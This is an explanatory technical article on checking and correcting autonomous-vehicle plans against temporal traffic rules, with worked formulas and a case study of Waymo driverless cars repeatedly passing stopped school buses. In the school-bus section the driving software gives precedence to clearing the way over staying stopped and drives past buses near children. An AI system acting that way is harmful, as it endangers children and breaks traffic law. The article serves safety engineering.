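# Temporal safety properties for autonomous vehicles: correcting sequences of driving actions at runtime

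## How a self-driving car plans, and what it means to check or correct it while it drives

An autonomous vehicle is a road vehicle driven by software, which detects the vehicle's surroundings, chooses a path, and operates the steering, brakes and lights. Traffic law applies to it as it does to a human driver. Some traffic rules, such as speed limits, apply to each instant separately. Many others apply to a stretch of driving. At a stop sign, for example, the vehicle must stop, wait, and only then enter the junction. Whether it has obeyed such a rule depends on what happened, in what order and for how long, so a single snapshot is not enough to tell.

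Researchers increasingly try to make vehicles follow such rules by checking and correcting their plans during the drive. They use formal methods, a branch of computer science. Engineers first used these methods to check digital circuits and computer programs, as Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues describe in *Formal Methods to Comply with Rules of the Road in Autonomous Driving*.

### One planning cycle

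Driving software often divides the work among modules that pass messages to one another. *REDriver* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) describes the layout shared by two open-source driving systems, Apollo and Autoware. A perception module processes readings from cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. A prediction step forecasts where other cars and pedestrians will be over the next few seconds and what the traffic lights will show. The motion planner combines this forecast with the map, the destination and the current state of the ego vehicle (the one the software controls) to plan a trajectory. A control module then converts the trajectory into commands for the brakes, accelerator, steering and lamps.

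A planned trajectory is a list of waypoints, each giving a future time and the position and speed the ego vehicle should have at that time. Sun and colleagues use an example with five waypoints, though a real trajectory typically has hundreds. The table shows their example alongside the forecast for the traffic light ahead.

| Time (s) | Distance travelled (m) | Speed (m/s) | Distance to stop line (m) | Forecast light |
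|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 7.01 | 44 | green |
| 2 | 13.34 | 6.13 | 30.66 | yellow |
| 4 | 24.83 | 5.44 | 19.17 | yellow |
| 6 | 35.85 | 5.09 | 8.15 | yellow |
| 8 | 44.75 | 3.89 | −0.75 | red |

The ego vehicle starts 44 m short of the stop line at about 25 km/h and slows down as the light changes, but not enough. At 8 seconds the light is red and the vehicle is 0.75 m over the line, still moving at 14 km/h. Because the list describes planned motion, software that reads it at time 0 can find the violation while there is still plenty of road left to prevent it.

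The ego vehicle will probably never drive this list to its end, because the planner keeps replacing it. The interval between one plan and the next is called the replanning cycle. *Traffic-Rule-Compliant Trajectory Repair via Satisfiability Modulo Theories and Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Xing and colleagues, 2024) reports tests on a real car that planned 5 seconds ahead and replanned every 0.2 seconds, so it drove about 4% of each plan before switching to the next. In the paper's simulator runs, the plans reached 3 seconds ahead and the cycle was 1 second. Frequent replacement keeps the plan up to date with the traffic, but it also means the planner can include a stop in one cycle and leave it out in the next.

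### Learned planners

The modular layout has lost ground to end-to-end driving, in which jointly trained neural networks map sensor readings to vehicle motion without hand-built interfaces in between. *FlashDrive* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) calls vision-language-action models the leading approach of this type. These models take in camera images and output a motion, and recent ones first write a short chain of reasoning.

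Even when a neural network handles everything between the camera and the steering wheel, the leading designs still output a trajectory that can be inspected. The model in NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) plans 6.4 seconds ahead, producing 64 waypoints at ten per second, each with a position and a heading. Internally it generates accelerations and path curvatures, and a simple model of vehicle motion relates these to positions. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) likewise describes a sequence of steering and acceleration actions that the software converts into a trajectory. A checker therefore gets much the same kind of list as it would from Apollo.

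Planning time varies much more. NVIDIA reports 99 milliseconds in its road tests. Alpamayo 1.5, a later model with 10 billion parameters, took 717 milliseconds on one graphics processor until Li and colleagues cut this to 151, which raised the rate from 1.4 to 6.6 plans a second. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 10 m in 717 milliseconds and 2 m in 151. *RAD-LAD* (2026) puts most language-based planners at two to three plans a second and describes a design that reaches ten. Checking and correcting a plan adds to this delay, so an enforcer for a slow planner must run quickly.

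Some networks turn pixels directly into steering commands without producing a trajectory, so a checker can examine only the present command. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) criticises such designs as opaque. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, also uses a learned planner. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one model that predicts the behaviour of other road users and generates trajectories, and a separate onboard layer that verifies them. The 2026 post adds that this layer checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws. Neither post lists the laws or gives the number of interventions, so they show that a large operator checks plans at runtime but reveal little about how well the check works.

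### Traces, properties, monitors and enforcers

To check a plan, software needs a description of what will happen and a precise statement of the rule. The description, called a trace, is a sequence of states of the vehicle and its surroundings, one for each time step. A recorded trace comes from the vehicle's log. A predicted trace combines the planned trajectory with the forecast, and the table above shows most of one. Sun and colleagues add values at each step, such as the density of fog and whether a pedestrian with priority is nearby. A few values are still unknown at this stage. For example, the planned trajectory does not include the state of the fog lights, which is unknown until the control module has issued its commands.

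A property is a condition that a trace either satisfies or violates. Mehdipour and colleagues distinguish safety properties (something bad never happens) from liveness properties (something good eventually happens). "Safety" here describes the logical form of the rule, so breaking the rule need not be dangerous. "Stay in lane at all times" is a safety property, although changing lanes is often acceptable. The stop-sign rule is also a safety property, since the bad event is crossing the line without having waited. Temporal safety properties therefore include much ordinary traffic law as well as collision avoidance.

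A monitor checks a trace against a property while the system runs and reports the result. It leaves the driving alone. An enforcer changes the driving so that the property holds. Sun and colleagues describe runtime enforcement as observing a running system and modifying it in a minimal way, and they turn "minimal" into a formula. The enforcer should maximise

(ρ(φ, π′) − ρ(φ, π)) / (|γ′ − γ| + |ζ′ − ζ|)

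where φ is the rule, π and π′ are the traces before and after the correction, γ and γ′ the planned trajectories, and ζ and ζ′ the control commands. The function ρ is the robustness, a number for the margin by which a trace satisfies or violates the rule. The numerator is thus the gain in compliance and the denominator is the amount of interference. An emergency stop might remove a violation, but it would usually score badly here because it alters so much of the plan.

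An enforcer needs a monitor or something equivalent inside it, and its mistakes matter more. A monitor's false alarm puts a spurious entry in a log, but an enforcer that acts on the same alarm makes the car brake in traffic for no reason. An enforcer also has to act before a violation happens, whereas a monitor can report it afterward. Lin and colleagues place a rule monitor and a correction layer between the planner and the control module and run both in every planning cycle. Neither needs access to the planner's internals. Other enforcers act on the commands or on the planner's settings.

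### Why testing beforehand is not enough

Developers test driving software heavily before release, using reconstructed accidents and critical scenarios generated by other programs. Sun and colleagues point out that a deployed vehicle may still meet a situation the tests didn't cover. Waymo's experience supports them. The company argues for large-scale simulation because nobody can find every edge case by driving on the road. It also writes that driving without a human on board reveals situations that simulation may leave out. Road driving and simulation each miss situations that the other would reveal, and there is no reason to think that together they reveal all of them.

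Learned planners have not removed the problem. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's head of onboard software, warns that even the best AI models hallucinate. Waymo has a commercial interest in saying so, since some of its rivals rely on a single end-to-end system. But NVIDIA builds end-to-end planners, and when it introduced Alpamayo-R1, it also called existing ones fragile in rare and safety-critical situations.

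Traffic rules pose an additional difficulty, because human drivers break them routinely and many learned planners imitate human drivers. Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, checked recorded traffic at two German intersections against a formal stop-sign rule. About 90% of the vehicles complied, but most of the vehicles never passed a stop sign, so more than 20% of those that did must have broken the rule. These drivers typically rolled slowly over the line without fully stopping. A planner that learned from such recordings would probably do the same, and a test that scores plans by their closeness to human driving would reward it.

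Runtime checks can miss violations when the car's perception is wrong. Sun and colleagues assume that the sensor data are accurate. If perception misses a stop sign, the predicted trace contains no stop sign, so a plan to drive straight through satisfies the rule. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces how errors in observation, prediction, planning or execution can each lead to an unsafe decision. A rule checker that relies on the car's own perception is best suited to catching planning errors, and testing has to deal with much of the rest.

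### Two rules, two kinds of correction

How hard it is to correct a plan depends greatly on the rule. Article 58 of China's road traffic regulations requires a vehicle in fog to have its fog lights and hazard lights on. In an example from Sun and colleagues, the fog measures 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, above their threshold of 0.5, and Apollo leaves both sets of lights off by default. Their enforcer switches the two commands to "on" just before they reach the vehicle, without changing any waypoints. The rule contains "always", so it formally covers the whole trace, but software can check it and correct violations one state at a time. If the correction comes a second late, the vehicle breaks the rule for that second and complies from then on.

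If the stop line in the table belongs to a stop sign, the rule formalised by Maierhofer and colleagues requires the vehicle to stand still behind the line for a set time before it enters the intersection. Both they and Lin and colleagues set that time to 3 seconds. At 7 m/s, with steady braking at 2 m/s², the ego vehicle needs about 12 m and 3.5 seconds to stop. It can hold its speed for the first 32 m, brake, come to rest at the line after roughly 8 seconds, and enter the intersection after 11. The plan in the table ends at 8 seconds, so it cannot include the wait. With a replanning cycle of 0.2 seconds, the wait spans 15 successive plans, and the vehicle breaks the rule if it follows a single plan that sets off after only 2 seconds of waiting.

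No single switch can enforce this rule, because the right action changes over time. The car should brake on the approach, stand still for 3 seconds, and then drive off. A late correction also helps far less than it did in the fog. If the enforcer brakes fully (at 8 m/s², say) only when the front bumper reaches the line, the car stops about 3 m beyond it. The car has then crossed without waiting the required 3 seconds, and no later command can correct that.

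What do rules about sequences look like when written precisely enough for software to check? Why are they so much harder to enforce than a rule about lamps? Which methods can enforce them while the car is driving?

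## Traffic rules that constrain a sequence of actions

A human driver who learns to "stop before entering" knows from experience how long to stand still, how close to the line to stop, and which stop counts. Software needs these details specified explicitly. Researchers specify them in temporal logic, a family of formal languages for conditions on how things change over time. Much of the work on correcting driving plans uses signal temporal logic (STL), which expresses conditions on measured quantities such as speed and distance.

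### The operators of signal temporal logic

The smallest STL formula is a predicate, a condition on the state at one time step. Lin and colleagues write each predicate as a function that must be greater than zero. For a speed limit of 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), the function is 13.9 minus the car's speed in m/s. Larger formulas are built from predicates with the usual connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and ⇒ (implies). An implication is true whenever its first part is false, so a car on a road without stop signs satisfies every rule about stop signs.

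Temporal operators then extend a condition over a stretch of time, which the numbers in brackets give in seconds.

| Operator | Written | True now if | Driving example |
|---|---|---|---|
| always | G[a,b] φ | φ holds at every time from a to b seconds ahead | G[0,5] (speed ≤ 13.9): the car keeps to 50 km/h for the next 5 seconds |
| eventually | F[a,b] φ | φ holds at some time from a to b seconds ahead | F[0,3] (speed < 0.5): the car almost stops at some point in the next 3 seconds |
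| until | φ U[a,b] ψ | ψ holds at some time from a to b seconds ahead, and φ holds from now through that time | standstill U[0,60] green: the car stands until the light turns green, which happens within a minute |
| once | O[a,b] φ | φ held at some time from a to b seconds ago | O[0,5] indicator_on: the indicator was on at some point in the last 5 seconds |
| historically | H[a,b] φ | φ held at every time from a to b seconds ago | H[0,3] standstill: the car has stood still for the last 3 seconds |

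An operator without brackets covers the rest of the trace or, if it is a past operator, everything back to the start. Lin and colleagues take only "until" and its past counterpart, "since", as basic operators and derive the others from them. "Eventually φ" is "true until φ", and "always φ" is "not eventually not φ". For example, a car always keeps to the speed limit if it never exceeds it. Sun and colleagues write "always" as □ and "eventually" as ◇.

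The operators are more useful when nested. Suppose a car's speed, measured once a second from time 0, is 5, 3, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 and 2 m/s. At time 6, H[0,3] standstill is true because the car has stood still since time 3. At time 7 it is false because the car is moving again. But O(H[0,3] standstill) is still true at time 7, because the car had completed a three-second halt at time 6. The stop-sign rule needs this combination because a car crossing the line is no longer standing still.

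### Speed limits and stop lines

Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, wrote a set of rules for German motorways in metric temporal logic. It has the same kinds of operators, but starts from statements that are simply true or false instead of from quantities. Their speed rule is

G( keeps_lane_speed_limit ∧ keeps_fov_speed_limit ∧ keeps_type_speed_limit ∧ keeps_braking_speed_limit )

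The rule requires the ego vehicle, at every moment, to keep to the posted limit, to a speed from which it can stop within its field of view, to the limit for its type of vehicle, and to a speed from which it can slow down comfortably for the next limit. Like the fog-light rule, this is not a rule about sequences, because it has no temporal operators inside the brackets. The G at the front doesn't change that. Lin and colleagues point out that all the formalised rules they build on start with G, because traffic rules apply at all times.

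The braking limit involves the future only because a car needs distance to slow down. Maierhofer and colleagues count braking harder than 2 m/s² as abrupt. If their limit on jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) is ignored, a car doing 120 km/h needs about 154 m to slow to 80 km/h at that rate. Any state with that speed and less distance left already breaks the rule, so the checker doesn't need the car's earlier states.

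At a stop sign, the car's history matters. Lin and colleagues write the German rule as

G( passing_stop_line ∧ at_traffic_sign_stop ∧ ¬relevant_traffic_light ⇒ O( H[0,t]( stop_line_in_front ∧ in_standstill ) ) )

Whenever a vehicle crosses the stop line at a stop sign, and no traffic light governs the junction, it must earlier have stood behind the line for t seconds without interruption. A vehicle counts as crossing when the line was in front of it at the previous time step and no longer is. A car that sets off too early has not met the waiting condition, so it breaks the rule at the moment it crosses.

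A car can therefore break the rule even if it crosses the line at the same speed and in the same place as a car that obeys it. A checker can distinguish the two only if it stores some information about what each car did earlier, and a timer that counts the seconds at standstill would be enough.

This formula still has gaps. "Once" has no time limit here, so on a long recorded trace, a car that halts properly at one stop sign could roll through the next without violating the formula. This hardly matters for a plan a few seconds long, and a limit such as O[0,10] would mostly fix it. Also, if stop_line_in_front were defined to be true anywhere on the approach, a three-second wait in a queue 40 m before the line would count as the halt.

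### Deadlines, order and priority

Section 4 of the German road traffic regulations requires a safe distance to the vehicle ahead. A driver can lose that distance through no fault of their own when another car cuts in, so the formal rule by Maierhofer and colleagues grants some time to restore it:

G( in_same_lane ∧ in_front_of ∧ ¬O[0,3]( cut_in ∧ P(¬cut_in) ) ⇒ keeps_safe_distance )

The operator P means "at the previous time step", so the part inside O is true only at the moment a cut-in begins. The full formula means that at every moment, if another vehicle is ahead in the same lane and did not begin to cut in during the last 3 seconds, the ego vehicle keeps a safe distance from it. The 3 seconds start when the other vehicle, still partly in its own lane, enters the ego vehicle's lane and heads into it.

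The safe distance itself comes from a braking calculation:

d = v²/(2a) − w²/(2b) + v·r

Here v and w are the speeds of the ego vehicle and the car ahead, a and b are their maximum decelerations, and r is the ego vehicle's reaction time. Maierhofer and colleagues set a to 10 m/s², b to 10.5 m/s² and r to 0.3 seconds. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) when a car travelling at 25 m/s begins to cut in 15 m ahead. The safe distance is 45 − 29.8 + 9, or about 24 m, so the gap is 9 m too short. If the ego vehicle immediately starts braking at a constant 2 m/s², the gap shrinks at first, but the safe distance shrinks faster as the speeds converge. After a little over 2.5 seconds both are just under 9 m, and the ego vehicle complies with less than half a second to spare.

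The published formula requires the safe distance at every moment after the three seconds. A more obvious way to write this deadline, "if a cut-in begins, then F[0,3] keeps_safe_distance", is weaker, because a car could satisfy it by restoring the gap for an instant and then getting too close again.

Rules about order need either a past operator or "until". For example, a rule that drivers must signal for 2 seconds (an illustrative figure) before turning could be written as G( turn_begins ⇒ H[0,2] indicator_on ). A car that switches on its indicator halfway through the turn breaks this rule because it signals and turns in the wrong order.

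Rules about priority add another difficulty, because they depend on what someone else will do. On German motorways, drivers should leave room for cars that are joining. Maierhofer and colleagues write this as

G( on_main_carriageway(ego) ∧ in_front_of(ego, other) ∧ on_access_ramp(other) ∧ F on_main_carriageway(other) ⇒ ¬( ¬in_right_lane(ego) ∧ F in_right_lane(ego) ) )

In words, the formula is "At every moment, if a vehicle ahead is on the access ramp and will later join the main carriageway, the ego vehicle does not move into the right-hand lane from another lane." When the ego vehicle has to decide, nobody knows yet whether the other car will join. Software that applies the rule to a plan must forecast this, and a wrong forecast can cause a needless restriction or a violation. The formula's "eventually" operator also has no time limit, so on a trace lasting a minute, the formula would forbid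 the ego vehicle to move right long after the other car had merged. The traces that Maierhofer and colleagues checked were only several seconds long.

### The red light, and constants that the law does not contain

Article 38 of the Chinese regulations prohibits vehicles from passing a red light, but allows them to turn right if they do not hinder others. For vehicles that are not turning right, Sun and colleagues translate the rule as

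G( light = red ∧ ( D(stopline) < 2 ∨ D(junction) < 2 ) ∧ direction ≠ right ⇒ F[0,3]( speed < 0.5 ) )

D is the distance ahead in metres. The formula means that, at every moment, if the light is red, the vehicle is less than 2 m from the stop line or the junction, and it is not turning right, then its speed drops below 0.5 m/s within the next 3 seconds. None of these three numbers is in the law. Sun and colleagues call them configurable constants that reduce its vagueness.

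The formula doesn't always match the law. In the planned trajectory, the car is 0.75 m past the line on red, moving at 3.89 m/s. If it then braked at 2 m/s², its speed would fall below 0.5 m/s after 1.7 seconds, and it would stop about 4.5 m beyond the line. It would satisfy the formula even though it had passed a red light. However, a car that stops at the line and then drives off while the light is still red violates the formula, because the requirement applies anew at every moment and the car doesn't slow down again.

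The clause for right turns also differs from the law, because it makes a permitted turn compulsory. If no vehicle or pedestrian with priority is within 20 m, the formula requires a car that is turning right to be moving faster than 0.5 m/s within 2 seconds. A cautious car that waits would violate the formula without breaking the law.

Maierhofer and colleagues explain that traffic law is imprecise because courts have to be able to judge cases in which evidence is missing. They argue that precise rules make sense for an autonomous vehicle because it records its surroundings. They start from the German regulations, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, court decisions and advice from lawyers. They then restate each rule in precise ordinary language, which lawyers can check, before choosing predicates and writing the formula. Even so, they chose many of the numbers themselves.

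| Notion in the rule | Constant | Chosen by |
|---|---|---|
| standing still on a motorway | at most 0.01 m/s | Maierhofer and colleagues |
| stopping at a red light | below 0.5 m/s within 3 seconds | Sun and colleagues |
| congestion | at least 3 vehicles ahead in the lane at 10 km/h or less | Maierhofer and colleagues |
| only slightly faster than traffic on the left | less than 20 km/h faster | Maierhofer and colleagues |
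| driving so slowly as to impede traffic | 54 km/h or more below the permitted or suggested speed | Maierhofer and colleagues |
| time to restore the gap after a cut-in | 3 seconds | Maierhofer and colleagues |

A car that creeps forward at 0.3 m/s has stopped by the Chinese formula and is still moving by the German motorway definition.

These choices can decide which drivers count as breaking the law. Maierhofer and colleagues checked more than 2,500 vehicles, most of them from recordings of German motorways. They found that 63% kept the safe distance throughout, 78% kept to the speed rule, and 37% obeyed every rule tested. The safe-distance figure is based on a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, which is quick for a human. For two cars travelling at 108 km/h, the formula requires a gap of about 11 m. With a reaction time of 1 second, it would require 32 m, and even fewer of the recorded drivers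 would have complied. An enforcer that uses the wrong constant will correct lawful driving or let violations through, however good its algorithm is.

### Safety and liveness

The three-second deadline after a cut-in is a safety property, although it resembles a liveness property in requiring something good to happen. A property is a safety property if every trace that violates it reaches a point after which no continuation can satisfy the property. Once the 3 seconds have passed without a safe gap, nothing the car does later can undo the violation.

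"The car eventually arrives at its destination" is a liveness property, because however a trace begins, some continuation would satisfy it. After an hour in a traffic jam, the car can still arrive, and no finite piece of driving can show that it never will. Adding any deadline, even "within ten hours", turns this into a safety property.

The distinction matters because an enforcer that only blocks actions can, at best, guarantee safety properties. It can stop the car from crossing a line too early, but blocking actions can't make the car reach its destination. A car that never leaves its parking space satisfies the rules on speed, distance and stop signs. Some traffic rules, however, require movement. Maierhofer and colleagues formalise a ban on stopping on a motorway outside congestion, unless the vehicle directly ahead is standing. This rule is still a safety property because the bad event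 is standing still.

"Until" combines both kinds. "Standstill until the light turns green" means that the car doesn't move before green and also that green eventually comes. The car controls only its own movement. If the light is broken and stays red, the waiting car violates the formula through no fault of its own. The same problem appears whenever the software checks a short plan: a car that correctly waits through all 5 seconds of its plan would fail the check if the forecast contained no green light. Logicians therefore often use "weak until", which the trace also satisfies if the first condition simply holds to the end:

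φ W ψ = (φ U ψ) ∨ G φ

Weak until is a safety property whenever φ and ψ are conditions on single moments. Rules of the form "stay stopped until" nearly always mean weak until.

### Stopped school buses

In the United States, a school bus that is picking up or dropping off children flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign on an arm. Other drivers have to stop and wait. In Texas, a driver breaks the law by failing to stop or to remain stopped when approaching such a bus. The duty to remain stopped can be written as

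G( bus_ahead ∧ signals_active ∧ in_standstill ⇒ ( in_standstill W ¬signals_active ) )

In words: whenever the vehicle stands before a bus with active signals, it stays where it is until the signals are off.

Waymo's driverless taxis broke this rule repeatedly. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation in October 2025 after a media report from Atlanta. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes the incident there on September 22. The car, with nobody at the wheel, came out of a side street on the right of the bus and stopped. It then drove around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and down the other side past the extended stop arm.

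Cameras on school buses in Austin, Texas, recorded more cases. In *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), a letter to Waymo dated November 20, lawyers for the school district, Austin ISD, counted 19 since the start of the school year. In one, a car drove past the bus moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road. NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* describes a November recording in which the car stopped for a crossing student, then accelerated before the student had left the road.

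School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that Kris Hafezizadeh, the district's head of transport, said the cars treated the bus like a stop sign and that some did not stop at all. His comparison matches how the two rules differ in logic. The stop-sign formula contains "once" because a driver who has come to a complete stop may go, while the school-bus formula contains "until" because having stopped does not by itself permit the driver to go. Hafezizadeh was describing how the cars behaved, though, and had no access to their software.

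#### The recall and the stated cause

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives the company's own explanation. The driving software includes features that keep the car from blocking priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. A release dated August 20, 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, when a car was waiting for a school bus, the software sometimes determined that the car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the way. The requirement to wait for the school bus conflicted with the requirement to keep clear of priority vehicles, and the software wrongly gave precedence to the second.

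The remedy stops the car from prioritizing getting out of the way over staying stopped for a bus with active signals. Waymo installed it on all 3,067 affected vehicles between November 5 and 17, 2025, and filed the recall on December 10. The company reported 12 related citations and no collisions.

The filing also shows that the formula above is incomplete. In the first event that Waymo linked to the defect, also on September 22, the car slowed to 5 mph and then carried on before the stop arm was back in. According to this account the car never stood still, so the first part of the implication was never true and the car satisfied the formula. A second rule has to cover such cases:

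G( bus_ahead ∧ signals_active ⇒ ( bus_ahead W ¬signals_active ) )

This means a bus with active signals stays ahead of the vehicle until the signals are off. Waymo does not say whether this event was the one in Atlanta. The date is the same, but NHTSA wrote that the Atlanta car initially stopped.

#### Violations after the remedy

Austin's letter reported five more violations after November 5, the day Waymo had assured the district that software updates were in place. Those five alone don't prove that the updates failed, because some cars did not receive them until November 17. That delay is less likely to explain later violations. School Transportation News reports that in early December the district lent Waymo seven buses for a four-hour test, and that two or three more violations followed. By mid-January 2026, the district had counted 24 violations in total.

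*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, describes one of these cases in detail. On January 12, a Waymo car in Austin met an oncoming school bus and was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a question to a remote assistant, a person in Michigan who advises the cars: was this a school bus with active signals? The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

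The defect stated in the recall was a wrong priority between two goals, whereas in this case a person gave the car a wrong fact. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause and does not describe how the software used that person's answer. If the software recorded the signals as inactive, a rule checker would have found no violation, just as it finds none when perception misses a stop sign.

On November 9, 2026, NHTSA announced a new inquiry covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents the regulator had identified took place after Waymo said the remedy was fully installed, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The inquiry will examine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports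 that the total number of incidents is not public and that Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026.

The public counts don't give a reliable total. For Atlanta, Claims Journal gives six violations, while Education Week (2026) reported in January that the city's schools had recorded nine since May 2025. The recall's explanation would not cover any that took place before the August release. There is also no published violation rate. Human drivers in Austin pass stopped school buses a little over 7,000 times a year, but they far outnumber Waymo's vehicles. NHTSA has asked Waymo how often each of its vehicles has encountered a stopped school bus, which is the figure needed to calculate a rate.

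#### What a check of each moment would miss

A checker that tests only common conditions at each moment (speed, lane position, distance to obstacles) could have approved many of these manoeuvres at every step. The cars set off slowly, and Waymo reports no collisions from the behaviour that led to the recall. A rule that the car must have stopped for the bus would also have missed several cases, because those cars had stopped.

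A better rule for single moments would forbid the car from being level with a bus whose signals are active, but it would detect the violation late. If the car waits 10 m short of the bus and pulls away at 1.5 m/s², it draws level after about 3.7 seconds, at almost 20 km/h. The car breaks the until-rule as soon as it starts moving, when it has covered a few centimetres and can still stop at once. By checking a planned trajectory, a checker could detect this violation before the car moved.

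NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) also treats the violation as one that spans a period of time. It covers passing a bus that is preparing to load or unload, loading or unloading, or finishing, and passing at any time while the stop arm is out. For incidents not already reportable under its standing order, NHTSA also asked for video from at least 30 seconds before each possible violation until at least 30 seconds after it ended.

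Such a check would probably have prevented many of the incidents behind the recall, if Waymo's account is right. By that account, the cars were already yielding to the bus when they decided to move, which suggests that they had recognised it and its signals. This is an inference, because Waymo has not published what the cars perceived in each case. It is also unknown whether the onboard layer that checks trajectories against traffic laws had a rule about school buses at the time.

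## Why correcting one action is often too late or not enough

The simplest enforcer checks the command the car is about to carry out and replaces it if it breaks a rule. This is enough for a rule about fog lights. With rules about sequences, the enforcer often acts too late, or it corrects one action and the violation returns at the next moment. This happens partly because the same action can be lawful or unlawful depending on what came before. It also happens because the last chance to prevent a violation comes before the violation itself, a moving car cannot pause or undo its actions, other road users act unexpectedly, and the planner may reverse a correction in its next plan.

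### The same action can be lawful or unlawful

The Vienna Convention defines the meaning of traffic lights in most of continental Europe. According to *Runtime Monitoring Approach to Safeguard Behavior of Autonomous Vehicles at Traffic Lights* (Aniculaesei and Elhajji, 2025), it forbids a vehicle to pass the stop line on amber unless the vehicle could not stop safely when the light appeared. A crossing can therefore break the rule because the car did not brake earlier, and by the time the car crosses the line, it is too late to correct that.

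Suppose two cars cross the line 3 seconds after the light turned amber, both at 20 m/s (72 km/h). Their position, speed and light are the same at that moment, but only one broke the rule. A safe stop here means a delay of 0.5 seconds followed by braking at 3 m/s². The first car held its speed throughout. It was 60 m from the line when the light changed and needed 77 m to stop, so it was allowed to go on. The second car was 51 m from the line at 14 m/s and could have stopped within 40 m, but it accelerated instead and broke the rule.

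As at a stop sign, an enforcer can tell these cars apart only if it has a record of the past, here whether the car could stop when the light changed. Even with that record, a car that is already at the line and moving at 20 m/s can no longer stop before the line.

### The last chance comes before the violation

Lin and colleagues describe this problem with two numbers. One is the time-to-violation, the first time step at which a planned trajectory breaks a rule. The software calculates it from the parts of the rule's formula. A single condition has the value of the step number if it fails at that step, and infinity if it holds. For "always", the software takes the smallest of these values, because the first failure breaks the rule. For "or" and "eventually", it takes the largest, because every alternative has to fail before the rule is broken.

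The time-to-comply is the last time step at which the car can still leave its planned trajectory and satisfy the rule:

TC = the largest k ≤ TV for which some inputs u(k), …, u(h−1) give a trajectory without a violation

Here TV is the time-to-violation, h is the final step of the plan, and the inputs are accelerations and steering movements within the vehicle's limits. The car follows the original plan before step k. If no step qualifies, the time-to-comply is minus infinity. If the plan breaks no rule, both times are infinite.

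Lin and colleagues give both values for three scenes from drone recordings of German traffic. Each time step lasts 0.2 seconds.

| Rule | Time-to-violation | Time-to-comply | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop line | step 15 (3.0 s) | step 12 (2.4 s) | 0.6 s |
| Priority at a junction | step 9 (1.8 s) | step 5 (1.0 s) | 0.8 s |
| Safe distance together with speed limit | step 13 (2.6 s) | step 12 (2.4 s) | 0.2 s |

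In all three scenes, full braking was the manoeuvre that could start latest and still prevent the violation. An enforcer that waited for the violation would have acted 0.2 to 0.8 seconds too late. The software estimates the time-to-comply from a few standard manoeuvres, so the true last moment to act may be slightly later. Three scenes are also too few to show what is typical.

The size of these differences follows from the car's stopping distance. A car at speed v that brakes at a constant rate a travels v²/(2a) before it stops. At constant speed it would cover that distance in v/(2a) seconds, so it must start braking at least that long before it would otherwise reach the line. At 10 m/s, this is 0.6 seconds with full braking at 8 m/s², as in the stop-line scene, and 2.5 seconds with gentler braking at 2 m/s². At 25 m/s, the two times rise to 1.6 and 6.3 seconds.

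The safe-distance rule probably allows a later correction because braking also reduces the distance the rule requires. In the formula from Maierhofer and colleagues, slowing from 30 to 28 m/s reduces the required distance by over 6 m, and a car braking at 10 m/s² does this in 0.2 seconds.

The time available for computing a correction depends on when the plan first shows the violation, and is not the difference shown in the table. In the priority scene, the car had 1 second from the start of the plan. A planner that takes 717 milliseconds, as Alpamayo 1.5 originally did, would use most of that second before a checker received the plan.

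### An amber light at 90 km/h

At a traffic light, the last chance can pass while the light is still green. Suppose a car approaches at 25 m/s (90 km/h), with the same delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 3 m/s². To stop, it needs

25 × 0.5 + 25²/(2 × 3) = 12.5 + 104.2 ≈ 117 m

If the amber light lasts 4 seconds, the car covers 100 m in that time at constant speed. The car can stop if it is more than 117 m from the line when the light changes, and it can enter the junction before the light turns red if it is less than 100 m away. Between 100 and 117 m, a stretch called the dilemma zone, it can do neither. For a car 110 m away when the light changes, the time-to-violation is 4.4 seconds and the time-to-comply is minus infinity.

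The car could escape the dilemma by breaking one of the assumptions. From 117 m, it could enter in time by accelerating at about 2.7 m/s², but it would reach 124 km/h. From 100 m, it could stop by braking at 3.6 m/s² instead of 3. A car can easily brake that hard on a dry road, so the dilemma there comes from the limit on braking, which protects passengers and the traffic behind. On ice, the limit could come from the tires' grip instead.

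A correction within the limits has to come before the light changes. The dilemma zone disappears if the stopping distance is no longer than the distance covered during amber:

0.5v + v²/6 ≤ 4v, which gives v ≤ 21 m/s (76 km/h)

Slowing from 25 to 21 m/s at 2 m/s² takes 2 seconds and 46 m. To reach 21 m/s before it is 117 m from the line, the car must start braking at about 163 m. A checker that tests only the current command would not trigger braking there, because the light is green and the car has broken no rule.

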